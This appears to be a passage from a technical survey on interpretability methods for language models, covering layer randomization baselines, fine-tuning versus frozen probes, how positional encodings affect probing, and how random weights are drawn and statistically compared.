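In *How Much Pretraining Does Structured Data Need?*, Fadlon and Bar (2026) repeated the top-down experiment on two decoders with about a billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B. They kept the embeddings and replaced the upper layers' weights with draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same standard deviation as the pretrained weights. Then they fine-tuned the models on two kinds of classification task.

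Five of the tasks used tables, with training sets of 734 to 39,074 rows. In each, the model predicted a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has heart disease or a bank client will subscribe to a deposit. Fadlon and Bar turned every row into text, so that a patient's record began "Age: 58, Sex: M". The other three tasks used ordinary text:

- SST-2, with 67,349 training sentences;
- SNLI, which asks how one sentence relates logically to another, with 549,367 training pairs;
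- TREC, which asks what type of answer a question calls for, with 5,452 training questions.

On the text tasks, accuracy rose gradually with the number of pretrained layers kept, although it levelled off earlier on TREC. On the tables, it levelled off almost immediately. Models that kept only the first one or two pretrained layers often matched the fully pretrained model, and some did slightly better.

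The random upper layers could have learned to replace the pretrained ones during fine-tuning. To check whether upper layers were needed, Fadlon and Bar removed them and connected the first layer directly to the output. Performance on the tables remained comparable to the full model's, so it didn't depend on having upper layers to fine-tune.

They conclude that the lower layers hold nearly all the transferable information for the table tasks. But when trained on the full training sets, even models with no pretrained contextual layers came close to the pretrained ones, so there was little benefit from pretraining to attribute to particular layers. The pretrained Llama had a perfect score on California Housing, so that dataset is a poor test of whether extra layers help.

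On the tables, pretraining helped most with about 128 to 512 training examples. With 32 examples, the models did badly with or without pretraining, and from about 1,024 the gap was narrow. On the text tasks, the pretrained models did substantially better at every training set size.

For the fully pretrained models, Fadlon and Bar tried both ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and reported the better result. They didn't use LoRA on the random models. This favours the pretrained models, so it may widen the gap on text, but it can't explain why the gap on the tables is small. The SNLI curves are less reliable than the others because Fadlon and Bar excluded runs with too many badly formatted answers, which left some points with one run instead of three and one point with none.

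They also trained probes on every frozen layer of the intact models. Accuracy was almost flat across the layers for the tables and rose steadily for the text tasks, much like the fine-tuning results. Probing and fine-tuning can therefore agree, although they disagreed for BERT. But the probes weren't tested on random layers, so the rising scores on text don't show how much of each layer's improvement required learned weights.

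### Why fine-tuning answers a different question

If the model is frozen, a random layer stays random, and the score measures what a probe can extract from the resulting vectors. Fine-tuning changes every layer, including the random one, so the final score measures how good a starting point the partly random model was for learning the task. This can differ from what its layers contained before fine-tuning.

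For example, suppose layer 2 of the four-layer model marks each word that follows "the", and a tagging probe relies on those marks. If the model is frozen, randomizing layer 2 removes the marks and the probe's accuracy drops. If the model is then fine-tuned, layer 2 may relearn to mark those words from a few thousand tagged sentences, and accuracy recovers. The small loss after fine-tuning would show that the function was easy to relearn, but not that the pretrained layer lacked it.

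Fine-tuning can add a lot to what a probe can read from a model. Griffiths and Musolesi interpret the gap between their frozen and fully fine-tuned models as the information about semantic roles that a model must learn during fine-tuning. A hybrid that scored well only after fine-tuning could also have learned much of that information during fine-tuning.

Random weights can even be a better starting point than learned ones. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, redrew the top one to six of the 24 blocks in BERT-Large, choosing the number for each task on validation data. They also redrew a small layer that prepares the output for classification. These are the average test accuracies on two tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another:

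| Task and training length | All blocks pretrained | Top blocks random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, standard | 69.5% | 72.6% | +3.1 |
| RTE, longer | 72.3% | 73.1% | +0.8 |
| MNLI with 1,000 examples, standard | 52.2% | 66.4% | +14.2 |
| MNLI with 1,000 examples, longer | 67.5% | 68.8% | +1.3 |

The top blocks may still have contained useful information about whether one sentence follows from another. Zhang, Wu and colleagues argue that these blocks may be too specialized to the pretraining task, which slows further learning. Longer training removed most of the difference, as expected if the problem was mainly slow learning. The apparent value of a layer's weights therefore depends on how long the model trains as well as how much data it has.

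Fine-tuning is the right test for deciding which weights to transfer to a new task. But it may underestimate how much a layer contributed to a probe's accuracy if the layer's function is easy to relearn, and overestimate it if the layer makes further training easier but adds nothing to the probe's score.

### Single random layers under frozen probes

Directly testing which layers' learned weights matter for probe accuracy would require randomizing one layer of a language model and training new probes without fine-tuning the model. No published study appears to have done this. The closest experiments use image models, and each differs from this test in an important way.

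*TOAST* (2024) replaced single layers of vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches, with a learned linear map rather than random weights, and then trained a new linear classifier on the model's output. In one model, ImageNet accuracy fell by 8.26% when the map replaced layer 1, by about 2% when it replaced any one of layers 3 to 5, and by 14.21% when it replaced layer 11. In another model, the late layers were among the easiest to replace.

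The drops were usually larger when TOAST kept the original classifier instead of training a new one. This supports the point about perplexity that a model's own output can degrade more than a new probe's accuracy. The linear map was meant to approximate the block it replaced, so later layers probably received more familiar input than a random block would have given them. The drops therefore show what each block does that a linear map can't, but not how much its learned weights improve on random ones.

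Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, randomized the weights of individual layers in nine convolutional image networks. They kept each layer's input the same and trained a linear probe on the layer's output. This is the comparison at depth 2 in the four-layer example, so the mismatch problem doesn't arise.

Their probe reconstructs the layer's input instead of predicting a label, and is scored by R². Learned weights preserved more of the input than random ones in some networks but not in others. A learned layer could score lower because it discards background detail that doesn't help to recognize an object, and discarding that detail might help a probe that predicts the object. The results therefore can't show which layers' learned weights help a probe that predicts labels.

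In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022) kept the pretrained weights in the lower blocks of image models and replaced those in the upper blocks with moment-matched random weights. They then fine-tuned the models before classifying medical images from the vectors at each layer, so the random blocks could learn before they were tested. The pretrained weights of early layers were the most useful in vision transformers, as in BERT, while in convolutional networks the benefit was spread more evenly across layers.

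A version for language models would need probe scores for each layer k on the output of layer k − 1, the output of the pretrained layer k, and the output of a layer k with random weights that receives the same input. Only the probes would need training, so the experiment would take little compute compared with fine-tuning a separate model for every layer. Pythia's original starting weights are public, so a researcher could also test whether resetting a layer to those weights affects a probe differently from drawing new random ones.

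## How much comes from position?

Most of the hybrids described so far kept their positional encoding. Chi, Hewitt and Manning, for example, randomized multilingual BERT's contextual layers but left its position vectors unchanged. Measuring what position contributes requires changing the encoding, and the effect depends on whether the model has another source of position information. A decoder does, but a bidirectional transformer such as BERT, in which every token can attend to every other, does not.

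### Why BERT can't represent word order without an encoding

Let X be a matrix with one row for each token's vector. With queries Q = XW_Q, keys K = XW_K and values V = XW_V, attention returns

Att(X) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where d is the number of dimensions and softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights. Multiplying X by a permutation matrix Π puts the words in a different order. The rows of Q, K and V then change order in the same way, so

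Att(ΠX) = softmax(ΠQKᵀΠᵀ/√d) ΠV = Π softmax(QKᵀ/√d) ΠᵀΠV = Π Att(X).

The second step works because softmax treats each row separately, and reordering the scores in a row only reorders the weights. The last step works because ΠᵀΠ is the identity matrix. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) gives this proof for a single attention layer, and *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends the result to the whole network. Each layer passes the reordering on to the next, and the feed-forward layers preserve it because they process each token separately.

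"The dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" contain the same five words, so without positional encoding, BERT would produce the same vector for "dog" in both sentences, at every layer. A probe that has to say whether the dog is biting or bitten would give the same answer for both sentences and be right about only one. No probe could beat 50% accuracy on a test set of such pairs, whatever the model's weights.

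Such a model still has an unordered list of the words in the sentence. This list is enough to distinguish "walk" in "They walk home" from "walk" in "Their walk home", and it can also show how long the sentence is.

### How a decoder can do without one

A decoder's causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) points out that the proof fails here because the mask depends on position and stays the same when the words are reordered. In "the dog bit the child", "dog" can attend only to "the" and itself. In "the child bit the dog", it can attend to all five words, so its vector is different.

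However, one layer doesn't capture the full word order. In "Ann saw Bob yesterday" and "Bob saw Ann yesterday", the word "yesterday" attends to the same four words, so its vector after one layer is the same in both sentences. But the only earlier word that "saw" attends to is "Ann" in the first sentence and "Bob" in the second. A second layer can pass that difference on to "yesterday".

A decoder can carry position information without any training. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, studied a random, frozen decoder with no positional encoding. They fed it random vectors instead of word embeddings, so probes couldn't use word identity. The probes had to predict each token's position in a sequence of 512. Always guessing the middle would give an average error of 128 positions. The probes did better,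 and they improved as the decoder got deeper.

The explanation starts from the fact that random attention is close to a plain average. At position m, the average covers m value vectors, and an average of more random vectors is smaller. If every weight has variance σ², each coordinate of the attention output has variance

d²σ⁴/m.

With GPT-like settings (d = 768, σ = 0.02), this value is 0.094 at position 1, 0.047 at position 2 and 0.0094 at position 10. It falls only from 0.00094 to 0.00093 between positions 100 and 101, so late positions are hard to tell apart. The rescaling step that follows could remove this signal, but Chi, Fan and colleagues show that it generally survives in individual dimensions.

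In a bidirectional model, every token averages over all L tokens in the sequence, so the variance is d²σ⁴/L everywhere. It contains no information about a token's position, but it does depend on the length of the text.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found another cue. Neighbouring positions get similar vectors because their averages share tokens. Positions 10 and 11, for example, have ten in common. If the value vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between positions j and k is √(j/k) for j < k, which is 0.91 for positions 5 and 6 but 0.50 for positions 5 and 20. Zuo and colleagues compared pairs of tokens with a third and measured how often the nearer one was also more similar to it. In small decoders built for tasks such as reversing a string of digits, the share was about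 50% at the embeddings. With random weights, it rose to between 97% and 99% after one layer and stayed at least that high. The trained models followed the pattern less closely, with a share of 76% to 85% in the sixth and last layer.

Trained decoders also use position. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained decoders with 1.3 billion parameters, and masked models based on RoBERTa, with four kinds of positional encoding. These included sinusoidal vectors, which are fixed patterns of sine and cosine waves, and ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

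| Encoding | Decoder's perplexity | Masked model's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned position vectors | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sinusoidal vectors | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 12.51 | 4.00 |

Removing the position encoding barely affected the decoder but ruined the masked model, though the two columns measure different tasks. Haviv and colleagues also trained a probe to predict each token's position, from 0 to 1,023, from the decoder without an encoding. The probe did no better than a random baseline on the first layer, but by the middle layers it did about as well as on a decoder with learned position vectors. When they shuffled the words before a token, the model's average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11, so the decoder was relying on word order.

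In the comparison with the masked model, part of the difference in perplexity could come from the training task. In *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) trained BERT on an artificial language with and without position vectors. The two versions performed about equally well with one hidden word per sentence, and the gap grew with the number of hidden words. Lasri and colleagues argue that decoders, which predict one token at a time, may have an easier task that needs less position information. That difference in tasks doesn't affect the probing result or the permutation argument. In their experiment, BERT without positions did behave like a model that treats its context as an unordered set.

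A fully random decoder isn't a position-free baseline for probing, because its causal mask supplies some position information even in a version of cell A(0, 0, 0) with no positional encoding. That information counts as part of the architecture contribution.

### Four ways to change the encoding

Researchers can intervene on position in at least four ways. For a bidirectional model with position vectors, they differ as follows:

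| Intervention | Can the model still tell positions apart correctly? | Do the layers get the kind of input they were trained on? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the encoding from a pretrained model | No | No |
| Shuffling the position indices at test time, differently for each sentence | No | Partly |
| Replacing learned vectors with fixed random ones | Yes | No |
| Pretraining without positions | No | Yes |

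Removing the position encoding means not adding the position vectors at layer 0. This removes all word-order information, but it also gives the pretrained layers inputs unlike those they were trained on. A drop in a probe's accuracy could come from either change.

Shuffling the indices keeps the vectors familiar. The words of "the dog bit the child" might receive the vectors for positions 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. If U contains the position vectors and f is the rest of the model, the permutation argument gives

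f(X + ΠU) = Π f(ΠᵀX + U).

When the position indices are shuffled but the words stay in place, BERT computes the same outputs as it would for a scrambled sentence, only in a different order. Acs and colleagues came close to this intervention when they shuffled all the words. In a decoder, shuffling the indices is not equivalent to shuffling the words, because the mask still follows the real word order, which doesn't match the shuffled indices.

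What the shuffling experiment measures depends on whether every sentence gets the same shuffle and whether the researcher trains a new probe on the altered vectors. If the shuffle is always the same, no information is lost, and a new probe can learn that the vector for position 3 now marks the first word. Without retraining, a drop in accuracy may show only that the old probe depended on the usual arrangement.

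In the grid, P = 0 means that fixed random vectors replace the learned position vectors. Each position still has its own vector, the same in every sentence, so a probe can still learn that the first word of an instruction is a verb. But the random vectors lack the structure that pretraining gave the learned ones, such as the similarity between neighbouring positions. The difference A(1, 1, 1) − A(1, 0, 1) therefore measures the value of the learned vectors to this particular model, including the effect of any mismatch between the random vectors and the model's layers, rather than how much accuracy comes from knowing a word's position.

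In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replaced the learned position vectors of a pretrained RoBERTa with sinusoidal ones, then fine-tuned it on five GLUE tasks. Scores fell significantly, even though sinusoidal vectors identify every position and place neighbours close together. The model still had all the position information it needed, but its layers had been trained to use that information in a different form, and fine-tuning didn't provide enough data for them to adapt.

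Pretraining a model without position encodings avoids the mismatch, since the layers learn to work without them. But it also changes the embeddings and contextual weights, so the comparison is between two different models rather than one model with and without position encodings.

### What changes with rotary encodings

Rotary encodings have no position vectors to redraw. Each attention layer groups the dimensions of its queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between two tokens then depends on their distance. If one pair turns by 10° per position, its angles are 30° and 40° at positions 3 and 4, and 70° and 80° at positions 7 and 8. Neighbours always differ by 10°, and a head that attends to the previous token can rely on that difference.

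Two of the interventions are easy to adapt to rotary encodings. Setting all the angles to zero removes the encoding, and calculating them from shuffled indices shuffles it. Both changes must be made in every layer that uses rotation, whereas BERT's position vectors need changing only once, at layer 0.

Fixed random vectors have no single obvious equivalent in rotary encoding, so "randomized positional encoding" could mean either of two experiments. A researcher could draw arbitrary angles for each position, such as 212° for position 3 and 45° for position 4. Each position would keep its angles, but neighbours would no longer differ by a constant amount. Alternatively, the researcher could draw a new speed of rotation. At 23° per position, all neighbours would differ by 23°, so distances could still be read from the angles, but in a form the pretrained heads weren't trained on.

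Rotary encoding probably has little effect when the contextual weights are random. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so untrained attention stays nearly uniform. Layer 0 of an untrained decoder with rotary encoding has no position information, and later layers should get most of theirs from the causal mask.

### RoBERTa pretrained on shuffled sentences

To test how much word order matters in pretraining, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pretrained versions of RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence so that none stayed in its place. In other versions, they shuffled groups of two to four words instead of single words. As a stricter control, they pretrained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which also removed information about which words occur together in a sentence.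 All these models had position vectors.

They froze the models and trained probes on ordinary sentences:

| What the probe predicts | Natural text | Shuffled sentences | Randomly drawn words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency links, nonlinear probe | 80.4 | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| Dependency links, linear probe | 66.3 | 56.2 | 65.7 |
| Tense of the main verb | 87.8 | 87.9 | 68.5 |
| Number of the subject | 85.1 | 83.5 | 71.3 |
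| Top-level phrases of the sentence | 78.3 | 70.9 | 61.5 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have been swapped | 81.8 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| Whether two clauses have been swapped | 70.9 | 57.0 | 56.3 |
| Sentence length, in categories | 78.9 | 88.3 | 86.7 |

On tense and number, a model pretrained on shuffled sentences did nearly as well as one pretrained on natural sentences. These features seem to depend mainly on which words occur together. On the two swap tasks, which depend directly on word order, the model pretrained on shuffled sentences scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

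In the dependency results, the model pretrained on randomly drawn words did at least as well as the one pretrained on shuffled sentences, although the scores varied a lot between runs. The random-word model can't have learned any grammar from its text. But the probe was trained on 12,543 parsed sentences in their natural order, and the model added a position vector to each word, so the probe could have learned to predict many of the links itself from words and positions.

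Sinha and colleagues also ran a test without a trained probe. They hid a verb and checked whether the model gave the grammatically correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. On Wikipedia sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb, the natural model was right 91.2% of the time and the shuffled one 59.0%, which suggests that shuffling had done more damage than the dependency probes suggested.

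They also pretrained a RoBERTa on natural text without position vectors and fine-tuned it along with the others. On PAWS, which asks whether two sentences made of nearly the same words mean the same thing, it scored 57.2%, about the same as a RoBERTa that started from random weights (56.6%). With position vectors, the model pretrained on shuffled sentences scored 89.7% and the one pretrained on natural text scored 94.5%. One reason position vectors helped even the model pretrained on shuffled sentences is that the fine-tuning sentences were in natural order. The model could learn to use that order during fine-tuning, which a bidirectional model can't do without position vectors.

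### What the shuffled models knew about order

Ravishankar and colleagues tested whether the shuffled models had also picked up word order in pretraining. They gave Sinha and colleagues' models ordinary sentences of up to 30 tokens and took word vectors from the last layer. One linear probe received the vectors of two words and predicted which came first. Another predicted a word's position and was tested only on words that did not occur in its training data.

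| RoBERTa pretrained on | Which word comes first (2,000 training examples) | Same, with 10,000 examples | Position (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 81.5% | 80.4% | 0.68 |
| Shuffled sentences | 66.0% | 71.8% | 0.60 |
| Natural text, no position vectors | 50.4% | 50.2% | 0.03 |

The 0.60 shows that the shuffled model preserved the positions it was given, which is a weaker claim than Ravishankar and colleagues' conclusion that it contains substantial information about the original order. The probing sentences were unshuffled, and the model added the correct position vector to every word at layer 0. The residual stream carries those vectors upwards, so a probe might also recover position from an untrained RoBERTa with random position vectors. Without that comparison, the score doesn't show that the shuffled model learned anything about word order.

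Their better evidence comes from the position vectors themselves. In the shuffled models, the similarity between two position vectors depended on the distance between the positions, a pattern that fixed random vectors wouldn't show. Something in the supposedly orderless text must have taught it to them, and Ravishankar and colleagues found three sources:

- Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them into pieces. The pieces of a long word therefore stayed together and in order, so the model could learn that neighbouring positions belong together.
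- Shuffling a short sentence often leaves some pairs of neighbouring words intact by chance.
- Some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones. High positions exist only in long sentences, so a word gives some information about which positions are likely.

Two small RoBERTa models were trained on randomly drawn words to test whether differences in word frequency between short and long sentences affect the position vectors. The vectors showed no pattern when short and long sentences drew on the same word frequencies. When the frequencies differed, a pattern appeared, even though the words were otherwise in random order.

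This makes the shuffled RoBERTa a poor stand-in for a model without order information and weakens the inference that pretraining needs little word order. The models had access to some local order, which helps a lot in parsing. Ravishankar and colleagues found that the shuffled model came closest to the natural one on dependencies between adjacent words. The gap between the natural model and the one without position vectors grew almost steadily with the distance between the words.

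Adding random or sinusoidal position vectors before fine-tuning brought no real improvement to the model pretrained without them. Position vectors seem to be of little use to contextual layers that didn't learn to use them in pretraining.

### Models that drop the encoding in some layers

Several recent decoders, such as SmolLM3 and Command R7B, use rotary position encoding in some layers and none in the others. To find out how this affects position information, Enouen and Galhotra (*Shifting Mechanisms*, 2026) probed three versions of a decoder with 665 million parameters. The first used rotary encoding and full attention in every layer. In the second, half the layers attended only to a window of 128 tokens. The third had the same windows but no position encoding in the layers with full attention.

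Each prompt listed 20 objects in boxes, with entries of the form "the hat is in Box C". A linear probe took the residual stream vector at the box's letter, halfway up the model, and predicted the entry's place in the list, from 1 to 20. As a control, another probe predicted the object. The models were first trained with a context of 16,000 tokens, which further training extended to 32,000.

| Version | Place in list, 16K | Place in list, 32K | Object, 16K | Object, 32K |
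|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary everywhere, full attention | 94.8% | 94.9% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Rotary everywhere, half the layers windowed | 91.6% | 92.7% | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Rotary in windowed layers only | 82.7% | 83.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

Removing rotary encoding from half the layers lowered accuracy by about 9 points compared with the windowed version that kept it. Object scores hardly changed, so the drop doesn't reflect a general decline in the probe's performance. These differences come from separately pretrained models, and they understate the value of position because the altered model still has rotary encoding in its other layers and a causal mask in all of them.

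Enouen and Galhotra also tested whether the models use this information. They copied internal vectors from one prompt into another, choosing the prompts so that the answer showed whether the model had looked for a place in the list or for an object. At 16K, the fully rotary model relied on place in the list in 17.6% of cases, compared with 10.0% for the partly encoding-free model, in which place was harder to decode.

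### Labels that follow position or length

In the list experiment, a probe could use token position to predict an entry's place in the list. Enouen and Galhotra randomized which object appeared where, so the probe couldn't infer an entry's place from its object, but later entries still had higher token positions. If every entry took exactly seven tokens, the seventh entry would always end at token 49, and a table of token positions would predict all 20 places perfectly. A high probe score would then be no evidence that the model counts entries. Adding words to some entries, as in "the small red hat", would break the fixed link between token position and place in the list, because token 49 could then belong to the fifth entry or the seventh.

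A position-only baseline detects this problem. The researcher trains a classifier on the same examples and labels as the probe, but gives it only the token's distance from the start, its distance from the end and the length of the text. All three can matter. For example, English sentences usually end in punctuation, so distance from the end predicts punctuation better than distance from the start. The classifier should be flexible enough to learn irregular patterns, such as a label that occurs only at positions 1 and 5.

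Text length is a particular risk when a probe reads the last token of a decoder, because that token's position is the length of the text. If the true statements in a dataset tend to be longer than the false ones, a probe for truth can do well by detecting length. The probe accuracies of 79% to 88% in Sinha and colleagues' table suggest that length is easy to detect in bidirectional models too.

A randomly initialized copy of the model can't replace the position baseline. An untrained decoder encodes position only weakly in long texts, while a pretrained model may encode it clearly. A probe on the random copy could then score near chance while a probe on the pretrained model scored well, and a position effect would look like something the model had learned about the label.

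A high position-only score shows only that the probe could be relying on position. To find out whether it is, researchers can match the two classes for length, or add neutral text so that each label occurs at many positions, and then test the probe again. If accuracy falls to chance, the probe was probably relying on position.

Some labels depend on word and position together. Suppose that "close" is always a verb at the start of a sentence, as in "Close the window", and always an adjective elsewhere. A lexical baseline can't separate the two uses, and a position-only baseline has no access to the word. Both could score poorly even though the word and its position together determine the tag. With BERT, a probe on layer 0 has both pieces of information if it is applied after the model adds the position vectors. With a rotary model, the researcher has to append the position to the embedding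 to provide both.

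## How should the random weights be drawn, and how many times?

The result of a randomization experiment can depend on how the researcher draws the random weights. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) trained a regression, which works like a probe, on GPT-2's internal vectors to predict people's brain responses to sentences. The regression did well above chance on an untrained GPT-2 with the default starting weights from the Hugging Face library. It scored about zero when they instead drew all the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, and other standard deviations made little difference. They conclude that the architecture alone doesn't explain the earlier success of untrained models, because that success depended on one particular way of setting the weights.

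The information an untrained model passes on can also be very simple. An untrained GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, explains some of the variation in brain responses, and *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (2026) found that position and word rate together account for over 98% of that explained variation.

### Five ways to draw the weights

| Draw | What survives from the pretrained weights | Question the baseline answers |
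|---|---|---|
| Original initialization, drawn afresh | Only the shapes of the matrices | Does the pretrained model beat an untrained one with the same architecture? |
| Saved step-0 checkpoint | Whatever training left unchanged | What did this training run add to its own starting point? |
| Moment-matched redraw | The mean and variance of each matrix | Do the learned weights matter beyond their overall size? |
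| Random orthonormal matrices | Only the shapes | How much can untrained layers provide if their matrices preserve distances? |
| Shuffled entries | Every value in each matrix, but not its place | Does the arrangement of the values matter? |

A moment-matched redraw and a shuffle differ most when a matrix contains a few extreme values. For example, if a matrix has the entries 0.01, −0.02, 0.03 and 0.90, shuffling keeps the 0.90 but may move it. A moment-matched redraw takes four new values from a normal distribution with mean 0.23 and standard deviation 0.39, so it usually produces several medium-sized entries instead of one large one. If the pretrained model beats the redraw but not the shuffle, the extreme values may matter more than their arrangement.

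The effect of a shuffle also depends on whether it moves single weights or larger groups of weights. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (2023) shuffled all the entries within each weight matrix or bias vector of its audio models. *Hierarchical Sparse Coding of Objects in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* compared three shuffles of image models, one of which moved whole filters and left each filter's contents intact. The equivalent in a transformer would be to shuffle whole hidden units in a feed-forward layer's first matrix. Each unit would still respond to the pattern it had learned, but the second matrix would apply a different unit's weights to its output. A probe might still benefit from those learned patterns, so this is a weaker form of randomization than shuffling single entries.

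A step-0 checkpoint is a single draw from the original initialization. Its advantage is that the pretrained model was trained from exactly these weights, but researchers need to check this. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examined versions of Pythia-160m that were supposed to start from different random weights. Their weights were unrelated to the standard model's at step 0 but identical to them at step 1, although the first update has a learning rate of zero and shouldn't change any weights. The final models were trained from the step-1 weights, so the step-0 checkpoints of these versions are valid random models but not the starting points of the trained ones.

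### How weight scale affects what a probe can read

The scale of the random weights determines how much the blocks add to the residual stream compared with the embedding already there.

The model first rescales a copy of each token's vector so that its coordinates have a variance of about 1. It then multiplies the copy by a value matrix and an output matrix. Multiplying by a random d × d matrix whose entries have standard deviation σ changes the variance by a factor of dσ². As in the calculation for position, uniform attention over m unrelated tokens divides the variance by m. With σ_V and σ_O for the two matrices and σ_E for the embeddings, the ratio of the attention output's variance to the embedding's is

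R = d² σ_V² σ_O² / (m σ_E²).

Doubling the standard deviation of both matrices therefore multiplies R by 16. Some initializations are designed to keep R small. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes one that limits the build-up of variance along the residual path by using a standard deviation of 0.02/√(2L) for certain layers in a model with L blocks. With 12 blocks, the standard deviation is 0.0041.

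To connect R to a probe's accuracy, suppose that noun embeddings have a component of +2σ_E along one direction and verb embeddings have a component of −2σ_E. Each of twelve attention layers then adds unrelated noise with variance Rσ_E². A probe that reads only this direction labels a fraction Φ(2/√(12R)) of the words correctly, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table uses d = 768 and m = 10, and the standard deviations for pretrained embeddings and for the redraw are invented.

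| Model | σ_E | σ_V | σ_O | R | Embedding's share of squared length after 12 layers | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at its starting scale | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0041 | 0.98 | 8% | 72% |
| Pretrained embeddings, other weights at starting scale | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0041 | 0.04 | 68% | 99.8% |
| Pretrained embeddings, moment-matched redraw | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 37 | 0.2% | 54% |

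The last two rows both belong in cell A(1, 1, 0), but the probe's accuracy is almost perfect in one and close to chance in the other. A real probe would do better than 54% because it can combine many directions. With 100 equally informative directions, the same calculation gives 83%, provided that the probe has enough training data to find them. The calculation also leaves out the feed-forward layers and the trace of the token's own embedding in the attention output.

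BERT rescales its embeddings before the first block, so σ_E is about 1 whatever the size of the embedding table. If all its matrices start with a standard deviation of 0.02, R is only 0.009 for a ten-token sentence. Attention in an untrained BERT should therefore change pretrained embeddings very little, but weights redrawn at a larger scale could obscure them.

A hybrid's score should therefore be reported with how its random weights were drawn. A harsher draw lowers the random baseline and makes the learned layers look better. Comparing the pretrained model with the higher of the random and layer-0 scores limits this problem, because layer 0 doesn't depend on the draw. But a smaller R isn't necessarily fairer, because trained blocks may write large outputs into the residual stream. A redraw that keeps their scale, like the one Heap and colleagues used, tests whether arbitrary outputs of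 that size would do as well.

### Layer normalization and output embeddings

Layer normalization rescales a vector, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. The gains start at 1 and the biases at 0, and they are easy to overlook when randomizing a model because they were never random. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* counts 148 parameter matrices and vectors in Pythia-160m. Only 50 of them start at random values, which are four matrices in each of the 12 blocks plus the input and output embeddings. The other 98 are gains and biases, which start at fixed values.

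The gains and biases inside the blocks should be treated as contextual weights and handled the same way as the matrices around them. If a hybrid with random layers keeps their pretrained values, it retains learned information about which coordinates to amplify. For the original initialization, the gains should be reset to 1 and the biases to 0. For a moment-matched redraw, both should be redrawn around their pretrained mean, and for a shuffle, both should be shuffled.

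Drawing the gains from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02 would make the signal entering each layer about 50 times weaker and reverse the sign of about half its coordinates. This might explain why one of Hosseini and colleagues' untrained models failed, if "all weights" in their description includes the gains. They checked that activity still reached the later layers, but the residual stream would carry it there even if the blocks added almost nothing.

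BERT has an extra normalization step that acts on the sum of the token and position vectors, between layer 0 and the first block. Grouping this step with the embeddings keeps the layer-0 input to the blocks unchanged when only C is random. A decoder's final normalization comes after the last block and belongs with the contextual weights. It doesn't affect a probe that reads the residual stream before that step.

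The output embeddings turn the last layer's vector into scores for the next token. In a tied model, they are the same table as the input embeddings, so randomizing one randomizes the other. The change to the output layer matters when the score comes from the model's own predictions, as in Zhong, Friedman and Chen's test of BERT's factual knowledge, but it doesn't affect an ordinary probe, which reads vectors before they reach that layer.

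An untied model has separate input and output embedding tables. Heap and colleagues kept both in their version with pretrained embeddings. *Transformers Are Born Biased* also held the input and output embeddings fixed between random draws, for a tied GPT-2 and an untied Llama-2, so that any variation in the models' preferred next tokens came from the blocks. The simplest choice for the grid is to put a tied table in E and leave an untied output table unchanged.

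### A test with B random models

A single random model doesn't show how much scores vary from one draw to the next. Appendix A of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a test that uses many draws. The researcher creates B random models, trains a probe on each, and counts how many score at least as high as the pretrained model. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random models scoring at least as high) / (B + 1).

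The null hypothesis is that the pretrained model's score comes from the same distribution as the random models' scores. If so, all B + 1 scores are equally likely to be the highest, so the pretrained model ranks first with probability 1/(B + 1). The numerator of the p-value counts the pretrained model itself plus every random model that matches or beats it. If 3 of 100 random models do, p = 4/101, or about 0.04.

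With B random models, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for B = 20 and 0.0099 for B = 100. A threshold of 0.05 produces false positives at most 5% of the time for any B, but the test may miss real differences when B is small.

Four random models can't produce a p-value below 0.2, but they can still give a rough idea of the variation. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), which compared image models with brain recordings, used four random versions of each architecture. The differences between versions were small for a vision transformer and larger for two convolutional networks, but the average random score stayed below the pretrained one in every case.

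The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the effect. With B = 100, it is 0.0099 whether the pretrained model beats the best random one by 0.1 points or by 30. Researchers therefore also need to report the difference in accuracy and the spread of the random scores.

A low p-value supports a claim only about the parts of the model that were randomized. Even when only the contextual weights were randomized and the p-value is low, the pretrained layers may still score below layer 0, as may have happened with the Pythia place names.

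### BERT against 100 random versions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to BERT on two tasks, with 100 random versions for each:

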